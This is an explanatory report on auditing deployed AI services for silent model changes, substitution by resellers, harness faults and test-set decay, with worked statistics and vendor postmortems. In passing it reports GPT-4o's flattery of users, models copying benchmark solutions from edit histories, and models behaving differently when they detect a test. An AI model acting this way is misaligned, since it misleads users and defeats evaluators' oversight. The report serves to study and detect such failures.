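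Suppose 2% of the genuine model's replies are untypical, compared with 50% of the substitute's, and the substitute handles 30% of requests. The expected share of untypical replies is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 50%, or 16.4%. With a 5% false alarm rate, 18 requests are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the substitution. If the substitute handled only 5% of requests, the expected share would be 4.4%, and the auditor would need more than 300 requests for the same chance. The auditor can also estimate the substitute's share of requests from the share of untypical replies. If 16.4% of replies are untypical, the estimate is (16.4 − 2)/(50 − 2), or 30%.

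In tests on commercial models, Zhang and colleagues detected a 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures include only pairs of models whose replies differed enough to qualify, so they would overstate how well the method works when the substitute closely resembles the original.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, check whether a model has changed by asking it about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where even its wrong answers tend to repeat. Their test detected all 155 substitutions they planted across 16 commercial services, and in simulations it detected 95% of cases in which another model handled 15% of requests. One audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, so weekly audits would cost about $35 a year. The test raised no alarm in 16 comparisons with an unchanged model, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate as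 high as 17%. Replacing a model with a different one is also easier to detect than a single step of fine-tuning, which may leave the model's knowledge of facts intact.

### Whether a detected change matters

Many of a model's answers can change without the model getting worse. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, researchers at Amazon tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 25,000 benchmark questions and then altered how it ran. The table gives some of the results, all at a temperature of zero.

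| Alteration | Questions where the verdict changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same set-up run again) | 1.3% | 0.0 points |
| Different graphics chips | 2.7% | +0.1 |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | 8.7% | 0.0 |
| 8-bit working memory for the text so far | 9.0% | −0.8 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.7 |

The two 8-bit versions changed almost the same number of verdicts, but only the one with 8-bit working memory was significantly less accurate. A sensitive fingerprint test would probably flag both, and the size of its alarm would not reliably show which change was more concerning. Some alarms also have trivial causes. When Zhu and colleagues applied a text-comparison test to one hosted model, it raised an alarm in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

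Behavioural tests can distinguish the two 8-bit versions, but they need far more data than B3IT, which needs 15 one-token replies to detect that something has changed. If 9% of verdicts change, the formula for comparing two models on the same questions gives a required sample of about 9,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.8 points. A behavioural test also covers only the behaviour it scores, so a toxicity audit would not detect that an assistant had begun to misquote exit fees.

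### Using a fingerprint to trigger a behavioural test

Chauvin and colleagues suggest running the cheap fingerprint test often and investigating more thoroughly when it raises an alarm. If the energy supplier ran the test every hour and its provider changed the model on a Tuesday, the supplier could have an alarm by Wednesday and run its 200 questions four times that day, instead of waiting until Monday. It would also know roughly when the change happened, so it could compare results from before and after. Getting the same speed by running the questions every hour would mean grading 33,600 answers a week.

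An hourly test needs a far stricter threshold than a weekly one, because limiting false alarms to about one a year requires a false alarm rate near 1 in 10,000. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how well a method works at such a strict one. The log-probability experiments included only 1,000 comparisons of each original model with itself, too few to measure so low a rate. A cheap remedy is to repeat the fingerprint with new requests and investigate only if both tests raise an alarm. If chance fluctuations are independent, two tests with a 1% false alarm rate will both raise a false alarm once in 10,000 times. But heavy server load can last for hours and affect both tests, so the supplier should first measure the false alarm rate on its own service for several weeks.

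The supplier should keep the Monday check even if the fingerprint raises no alarm. Sending "x" directly to the provider's model bypasses the supplier's own instructions, help documents and tools, so the fingerprint would not detect a fault in any of those. It could also miss some changes at the provider, because it uses only the first token of each answer. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that makes answers shorter at busy times. The supplier could send the fingerprint prompts through its whole assistant, but this would cost more, and it would have to search again for prompts where no single first token is clearly the most likely.

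### How accidental faults differ from planted changes

The detection rates in these experiments are averages over changes that the researchers chose. The AUC of 0.915 covers versions of a model that range from almost untouched to ruined, and a different mix would give a different figure for the same method. Nobody knows how often real faults resemble each kind of change. TinyChange alters only the weights, so it includes no rewritten instructions, faulty routers or image-handling bugs. Most of the models also had fewer than 10 billion weights and ran on the researchers' own machines, where outputs may vary less than on a commercial service with several kinds of hardware.

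Most planted changes affect every request, while an accidental fault may affect only one server or one type of conversation. If a faulty server handles 10% of the supplier's requests and halves the pass rate on them, the Monday score falls by only 4.6 points on average. The experiments with partial substitution cover this case, but they usually divert requests at random. If a fault appears only in long conversations, one-letter prompts will never trigger it. Richter and colleagues say their audit isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a rare input sets off.

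Planted changes can also mislead people who design test sets. *When LLMs get significantly worse* recommends removing questions whose verdict is unlikely to change. On one large benchmark, the researchers found these by running the original model ten times with added randomness. Removing them cut the set by almost half and kept 86% to 89% of the changed verdicts in two quantised versions. But quantisation mostly affects questions where the model was already unsure, while a server bug might be just as likely to affect the easy questions that were removed.

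The same experiments did uncover one fault that nobody had planted. A 4-bit version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. When the researchers spot-checked it with different software, the loss was much smaller, which suggested a bug in vLLM, the program they had used to run the model. But a few dozen questions would be enough to reveal a fall of 39 points, so this case gives little indication of the chance of catching a small one.

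## What repeated testing has found in public AI services

People who test a commercial AI service from outside usually don't know whether it has changed, so they have to infer this from the results, whereas laboratory researchers know which models they have altered. The first widely read attempt showed that such inferences can easily be wrong.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. One test asked whether given numbers were prime. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy on this test had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

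Every number in that test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "not prime". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out and argued that GPT-4's default answer had changed, rather than that it had lost an ability. Scores on primes alone couldn't distinguish the two.

Chen and colleagues later added composite (non-prime) numbers to the test, and the reported fall in accuracy became 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. On a set with as many composites as primes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The June version scored barely above that, but the March version must have been able to tell many primes from composites. If the results on primes stayed as first reported, the March version got about 70% of the composites right and the June version nearly all of them. The change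 in default answer therefore explains most of the fall first reported, but not all of the difference between the versions. Chen and colleagues attribute part of that difference to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked.

The energy supplier should likewise include tariffs without an exit fee in its questions about exit fees, and score the two kinds of tariff separately. If every question were about a tariff with a fee, an assistant that had begun telling all customers to expect one would score 100%.

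The study is also weak evidence that providers change models secretly, because the versions it compared were openly different, as Chauvin and colleagues note. Its results were also mixed. GPT-3.5 improved on the prime numbers, and GPT-4 improved on questions that required several pieces of knowledge, but both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

### Hourly requests to 189 services

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in services whose names stayed the same. They used log-probability tracking, which checks whether the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its reply change over time. For more than four months in 2025, they sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one provider.

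Each hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average and also exceeded 1.0 in absolute terms. The first condition was meant to keep endpoints with erratic results from causing constant alarms. The differences are in natural logarithms, so a difference of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the most likely tokens had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This test is much coarser than the one that detected a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory.

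The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. "Years observed" in the table adds up the time for all of a provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Endpoints | Years observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
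| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hosting companies can alter these models before running them, though customers might expect them to be the most stable. The share is high partly because most of the endpoints the researchers watched served open-weight models. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure are counted as the hosts of closed models, the rates are about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year for open-weight models and 0.3 for closed ones. The open-weight rate is still about four times as high, but the closed-model rate is based on only three changes.

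OpenAI may have made changes even though none were found. Finding none in 6.9 years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year, and the rule would miss small changes. It would also miss a change that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks, because no two neighbouring days would differ much.

Chauvin and colleagues had no independent record of what the providers had done. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, but Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nebius's answer makes the alarms more believable, but it doesn't confirm any particular one.

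Some of the changes may also have been harmless. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens looked different after the change but had the same probabilities. The researchers suspect a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens and back. Two of the 37 changes appeared in both the free and paid versions of a model, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

This kind of monitoring depends on what providers allow. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which blocked the researchers' one-token requests there.

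### The Marginlab coding tracker

Other trackers give models tasks, because log probabilities can't show whether a model has become less useful. Marginlab, which describes itself as independent of the model providers, tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It built its tracker after Anthropic published an account of faults in its models in September 2025, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. Every day, Claude Code attempts 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software engineering problems. Marginlab runs them in the program customers use, so the results depend on both the model and Anthropic's software around it.

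In January 2026, a tracker that runs daily benchmarks on Claude Code showed a pass rate of 54% over 655 attempts, compared with a baseline of 58%. In *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, qwesr123, a user of a programmers' forum, reported this as a statistically significant drop over the past month.

The drop from 58% to 54% is significant only if the baseline is exact. The 95% interval for 54% of 655 attempts runs from 50.2% to 57.8%, which just excludes 58%. But the baseline is also an estimate. The table shows how the result depends on the number of baseline attempts, assuming that all attempts are independent.

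| Attempts behind the 58% baseline | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a gap of 4 points or more with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline known exactly | 1.9 points | 4% |
| 6,500 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 1,400 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 655 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 350 | 3.3 | 22% |

At 50 attempts a day, 6,500 attempts would take 130 days, but Opus 4.5, the model Claude Code was using, had been available for only about two months. By this calculation, there was too little data to support the alarm.

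A gap this large would be less likely to arise by chance if the tracker repeats the same tasks, because their difficulty would cancel out and only the run noise would matter. If run noise makes up half of the total variance and the baseline also comes from 655 attempts, the chance would be 4% instead of 14%. Marginlab could settle the question by comparing the results task by task. Even a 4% result would be modest evidence, because the tracker tests daily, weekly and monthly figures and updates them every day, which makes false alarms more likely.

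A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team offered an explanation in the same forum, saying that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. A fault that short can't easily account for the monthly figure. Two days contribute about 100 of the 655 attempts, so the pass rate on those days would have had to drop to about 32% to bring the average down from 58% to 54%. That 26-point fall is nearly twice the drop that triggers the tracker's single-day alarm. Forum users quoted a daily score of 50%. If both days had scored that, the fault would have lowered the monthly figure by only 1.2 points, and the rest of the decline would have to come from some other fault or from chance.

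A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark on which SWE-Bench-Pro is modelled, criticised the tracker's sample in the same discussion and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs would reduce the standard error of a daily score from 7 points to about 1.3, if all attempts were independent. But the tracker's operator said 50 attempts a day would cost $100 to $150 through Anthropic's paid interface, and used a $200 monthly subscription instead. At the paid interface's prices, the recommended sample would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day. Chauvin and colleagues mention a smaller project, DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

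The co-author also warned that overloaded servers could affect the score. Other users objected that a tracker should count this effect, since customers have to use the same servers. Both points are reasons to spread the runs across the day, because a single daily run can't show whether a low score lasted an hour or all day.

### Later results and other trackers

By the time Marginlab was testing Opus 4.6, its page listed the minimum change for a significant result as 13.8 percentage points for 50 attempts, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. These thresholds are no wider than a single sample's margin of error, so they still leave out the baseline's error. If the baseline and the new result each came from 350 attempts, the difference would have to be about 7.4 points to be significant, assuming independent attempts and a pass rate near 56%.

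The tracker also records running time, cost, and the number of tokens and tool calls. These can reveal a change that the pass rate misses, for example if the agent still solves a task but needs twice as many steps.

A normal reading from such a tracker is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. When users complained about Claude Code with Opus 4.6, one noted that the tracker's status was "nominal". Anthropic later confirmed three faults in Claude Code, the first dating from 4 March 2026, and said it had resolved all of them by 20 April. A fault that lowered the true pass rate by 4.8 points would push the weekly score past its threshold only about half the time.

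qwesr123 reports in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* that the tracker uses the latest releases of Claude Code. This reflects what customers get, but it also complicates repeated testing because the harness, the software around the model, keeps changing even when the model doesn't.

*Did They Nerf Claude?* gives Claude models 50 expert-level science questions twice a day. Its operator has removed 27 runs from the record. Six had used 200 questions instead of 50, and the other 21 had hit a subscription's usage cap or failed partway through. Counting the failures in those 21 runs as wrong answers would have made the model look less knowledgeable than it was, but deleting the runs hides failures that a customer might have noticed. The energy supplier should keep a separate count of incomplete runs, with its own tolerance band.

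A tracker's operator can also read too much into one day. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports a "real, recent drift" in Claude Code because the latest daily score was about 52%, against a baseline of 65%. If that score came from 50 tasks, an unchanged agent would score at least that far from the baseline about 5% of the time, or on about five of the 95 days. Brown, who sells a service for switching between models, also advises readers not to trust a single bad day.

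Brown's data are more convincing about a change of version. The baseline, a 14-day median, rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to 65% with Opus 4.7. At 50 tasks a day, this 11-point rise is more than three standard errors. A tracker of this size can therefore confirm a substantial upgrade, but a fault that lowered the score by 3 or 4 points would be hard to detect.

### Checking whether a reseller supplies the advertised model

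Some deployers buy access through a reseller, also called a relay, which forwards requests to models from many companies. A dishonest reseller could charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this. The researchers tried it on substitutions they had arranged themselves, so their results don't show how often resellers cheat. For that, they cite *Real Money, Fake Models*, a separate study that found deceptive claims among unofficial services.

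The test asks a model to choose from a short list, for example of letters, numbers or colours. As with random digits, each model has its own preferences. The auditor first puts five prompts to the official service 1,000 times each and records how often it picks each option. The auditor then puts each prompt to the reseller 50 times. For each prompt, a chi-squared test gives a p-value *p*ⱼ, the chance of a difference at least this large if both services use the same model in the same way. The last step combines the five p-values:

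$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

Suppose four prompts show nothing unusual, with p-values of 0.5, and a fifth has a p-value of 0.001. The first four add nothing to the sum, and the combined p-value is 0.005, whereas a simple average would be 0.4. With this formula, one prompt can therefore reveal a difference between two models even if they make similar choices on all the others.

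Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute. For each of the four advertised models they examined more closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests per audit. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the official record cost less than $1 to collect.

That success rate is a poor measure of false alarms because it averages over 15 substitutions and only one honest reseller. If the test caught every substitution, it could have wrongly flagged the honest reseller in up to 8% of audits and still scored 99.5%.

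Harmless differences in settings are a bigger problem. Miao and colleagues kept the advertised model but changed its instructions or settings. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, minor changes such as a neutral standing instruction triggered an alarm in at most 31% of audits. With DeepSeek Flash, moderate changes such as asking for lower-case answers triggered an alarm in at least 99%. An alarm therefore shows that the reseller's service behaves differently from the official one, but not that the reseller has swapped the model. The official model may also have changed since the auditor recorded its answers, so the auditor should record new ones before accusing the reseller.

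A reseller might divert only some requests to a substitute model. In simulations where half of the requests were diverted, 250 requests were enough to estimate the diverted share with a typical error of 6 percentage points. The simulations assumed that the reseller treated audit prompts like any others. A reseller that recognised the audit prompts could send them all to the genuine model and pass.

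### Finding the cause without the provider's change log

Hourly requests can date a large, sudden change to within about a day, and repeated tasks can measure its effect on those tasks. Neither can show why the change happened, because quantising a model to save money and a server bug may lower the score by the same amount.

Outsiders can narrow down the cause of a decline by adding controls. Marginlab could run its tasks on the latest release of Claude Code, on an older release with the same model, and on an open-weight model on its own machines. If results got worse only on the latest release, the likely cause would be Anthropic's update to the harness. If they got worse on both releases but not on the open-weight model, the cause would more likely be Anthropic's model or servers. If they got worse on all three, Marginlab should first check its own equipment. In January, running an older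 release would have directly tested Anthropic's explanation, because a fault introduced on 26 January should not have affected earlier software.

Even with these controls, an outsider can't distinguish new weights from a change to the servers without information from the provider. A dated change log would also simplify the statistics, because the outsider could make one comparison of the results before and after a known change. Without the date, the outsider has to test every day as a possible change date and set a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. The energy supplier has an advantage over a public tracker because it can log every change to its own instructions, tools and documents, and needs the provider's records only for other changes.

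## Failures that fixed tests missed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how their models got worse for users despite the companies' own tests. These accounts give dates and causes, which outside testers lack. Three such cases involved GPT-4o in April 2025, Claude's servers in August and September 2025, and Claude Code in March and April 2026.

These cases can't show how often fixed tests fail, because companies have little reason to publish reports on faults that their tests caught before release. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its servers. Some incidents are explained in far less detail. For example, the opening notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) lists three affected services but gives no cause.

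### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. Users complained (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

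OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to its training. The model learned partly from reward signals, scores that determine which kinds of answer training makes more likely. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery.

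The model had done well on the standard test sets and in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the A/B users liked it. None of the release tests measured flattery, although the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn.

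OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over personality or reliability problems, even if the scores looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions.

### Three server faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Main fix |
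|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| The likeliest next token sometimes disappeared | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long conversations. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

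The stray characters included Thai or Chinese text in answers to English questions. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a problem similar to the disappearing token. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

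Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks had not shown the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and finishes the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and it committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

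### Three changes to Claude Code

The spring 2026 faults were all in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says customers who used the models directly through its paid interface were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. It made the change because long periods of thinking had made the program appear frozen. According to Anthropic, its tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, and it judged the loss acceptable. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that internal tests caught none of the three problems behind the complaints, which contradicts Anthropic's account.

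The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once to save time and money. Instead, it deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning available, which made it forgetful and repetitive.

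The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and trials by staff. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in final answers unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the word limits on 20 April.

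A single bad result among many evaluations is weak evidence, because each evaluation adds another chance of a false alarm. The drop is more convincing because it appeared in two models, although Anthropic gives no margin of error. Deleting one instruction was also easy, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to justify it.

Users again noticed first. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had become more likely to start editing code without researching it first. The energy supplier could similarly record, for example, how often its assistant opens a help document before answering. This can reveal a change before the share of acceptable answers falls.

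Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers have. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the standing instructions, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

### Why the tests missed these faults

The GPT-4o update changed a behaviour that no release test measured, so asking more of the same questions would not have helped. The energy supplier can reduce this risk by checking that each of its written rules has a test question.

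The bug that deleted reasoning appeared only in certain sessions. The supplier starts a new conversation for each of its 200 questions, so its Monday check could never trigger such a bug. To catch one, the supplier would need a few scripted conversations that pause for more than an hour and then continue. These take longer to run, and a ten-message script may produce only one verdict.

Tests can also miss a fault because they run on a different version of the product. Some of Anthropic's staff were using a build meant for testing new features. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may be another example. After users complained in October 2025 that it had got worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that OpenAI had found several small problems but no conclusive large one. A user's account with a similar title, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, describes a fault that shipped on 1 October,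 which the user traced the following January. It came from a security measure that ran at start-up in release builds, so tests on a development build might not have triggered it. The supplier should send its test questions through the same website or app that its customers use.

Other effects were too small for the tests to detect. Detecting a 3-point fall reliably can take about 2,000 tasks, but the public tracker's alarm of January 2026 was based on 50 a day. Anthropic's routing fault would have been even harder to detect at first, when it affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, it would affect one or two of the supplier's 200 questions on average. Even if every affected answer failed, the score would fall by 0.8 points, less than its normal variation between runs.

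An average can also hide serious harm to a few users. In Anthropic's case, a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again with follow-up requests. Suppose 1,000 users each send ten messages and 80 of the 10,000 answers are bad. The average is the same whether 80 users get one bad answer each or eight users get only bad answers. The supplier should also count how many users receive several bad answers.

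The lower reasoning effort doesn't fit any of these explanations, because Anthropic had measured its effect. The company's tolerance was wider than its users'.

### How a test set loses its value

A test set can become less useful even if nobody changes it. One reason is leakage, where a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that OpenAI stopped using to report results in February 2026.

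OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks as the first of two reasons. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests rejected correct repairs because, for example, they required a function name that was not in the task description. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved all the remaining tasks would score about 84%, unless it also passed some flawed ones by guessing or remembering the missing details. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

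The other reason is leakage. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it correctly recalled which software release had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice a few months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and reports that pass rates on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions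 from the projects' edit histories, which they could access in the test environment.

These flaws also make a test set worse at detecting change. A task that always fails can't reveal a decline, and a model that has memorized an answer may keep giving it after losing the ability to work it out. The supplier keeps its questions private but sends them to its provider every Monday, so they stay out of training data only if the provider doesn't train on customers' requests.

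Tuning to the test is a risk even when the questions stay secret. Suppose the supplier's staff try ten equally good versions of the assistant's instructions, run the 200 questions once on each and keep the version with the highest score. If each version's true pass rate is 92%, the one they keep will score about 93.5% on average, purely by luck. Staff who rewrite the instructions to fix particular failed questions make a real improvement, but it may not extend to other questions.

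A test set becomes saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one safety benchmark. Questions that a model almost always passes give little information about its ability, so a saturated set is poor at revealing a gradual decline. *GIM* (2026) uses item response theory to identify saturated questions for retirement. Its method gives more weight to informative questions and separates quantised versions of Google's Gemma 4 whose plain averages are very similar.

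*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can sometimes tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

### Private reserves and replacement questions

To detect tuning, the supplier can keep 50 reserve questions that the people who edit the assistant never see. If the main score rises by 4 points over several months and the reserve score doesn't, the improvement is probably limited to the familiar questions. The score from a single run of 50 questions has a standard deviation of about 2 points if the questions resemble those in the main set, so staff should average at least four runs. Once a reserve question has guided a repair, it belongs in the main set and someone has to write a replacement. Writing questions is the largest part of the work. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately, but calls this approach resource-intensive.

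Old questions also need replacing, for instance when a tariff closes. But a new question may be harder than the one it replaces, so the score can change even if the assistant hasn't changed. Examiners have the same problem with different versions of an exam. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that examiners link versions through questions that appear in both or through people who take both.

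The supplier can use both kinds of link. Suppose it replaces 40 of its 200 questions. The approved assistant passes 146 of the 160 remaining questions on average, and passed 38 of the 40 replaced questions. Staff run the approved assistant on the new questions ten times, and it passes an average of 34. The new baseline is 146 + 34 = 180, or 90%. If the assistant passes 178 the following Monday, its score has fallen by 1 point. Comparing that score with the old baseline of 92% would wrongly suggest a fall of 3 points. With ten runs, the new questions add an error of about 0.1 points to the baseline, compared with about 0.5 points for a single run.

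This method requires access to the approved version. If the provider has retired it, staff have to use the current assistant, which may already have got worse. Resetting the whole baseline each time would hide a gradual decline, because five falls of 1 point would total 5 points without any of them breaching a 3-point tolerance. Staff should therefore keep the original baseline for the 160 old questions. If the current assistant scores 1 point below that baseline, they can add 1 point to its score on the new questions to estimate the approved version's score. This assumes that the decline affected both groups of questions equally.

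Public benchmarks can use a more elaborate method. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues use many models' results to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of an initial set of questions. They keep those values fixed for a smaller group of anchor questions, then estimate the values for each new set on the same scale. With 100 anchors per dataset, their predictions of full scores were off by 2 to 3 points on average. That error is too large for a supplier with a 3-point tolerance, and the method, like those for shrinking a test set, needs results from dozens of models.

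Anchors can also become obsolete. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that an anchor set may contain too few suitable questions for a model whose ability is outside the range of the models used to build the set. The benchmark's developers must then generate new questions near the limit of what that model can do.

The supplier can more easily copy a practice from language exams. *AutoIRT* (2024) describes how the Duolingo English Test pilots new questions to collect data on them. The supplier could add new questions to the Monday run for a few weeks without counting them in the score. This would reveal unclear wording and grading mistakes.

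A change to the testing software, or harness, needs the same care as a change to the questions. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded the harness and raised the token limits for its own runs of SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch re-ran key models, and its default graph now leaves out the older results.

### Staged release and live sampling

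A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, which limits the harm if the tests have missed something. Suppose the supplier has 10,000 conversations a week and sends 5% of them to the new version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptable answers from 92% to 89%, it needs to grade about 1,500 conversations from each version. This takes three weeks and, at two minutes per conversation, 100 hours of staff time. If each conversation has one graded answer, the fall would cause about 45 extra bad answers in that time, compared with about 900 in a full release.

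A small trial is useful only if someone measures the right thing. Good A/B test results encouraged OpenAI to release the flattering model. Anthropic usually releases changes to small groups first, but this didn't prevent the faults of 2025. The supplier also can't gradually release a change that its provider makes without notice.

Live sampling covers changes from any source, but a small random sample will often miss rare faults and rare questions. The supplier can improve its chances of catching rare faults by sampling separately from conversations that customers resumed after a break, unusually long ones and those that ended in a complaint. Staff then have to read more personal information, so the supplier needs rules on who may see it and for how long.

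Complaints are most useful when compared with a dated list of changes. When negative reports about Claude spiked on 29 August 2025, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the server change it had made that day. With little effort, the supplier could plot daily complaints on the same chart as its own changes and its provider's announcements.

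## Model risk management in finance and how far it carries over

Banks use quantitative models to approve loans, price investments and estimate possible losses, and a faulty model can cost them a lot of money. Model risk management is their practice of validating, monitoring and controlling these models. American supervisors have published guidance on parts of it since the 1990s, which the energy supplier can read to see how another industry organises checks on models already in use.

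### How a bank controls a model

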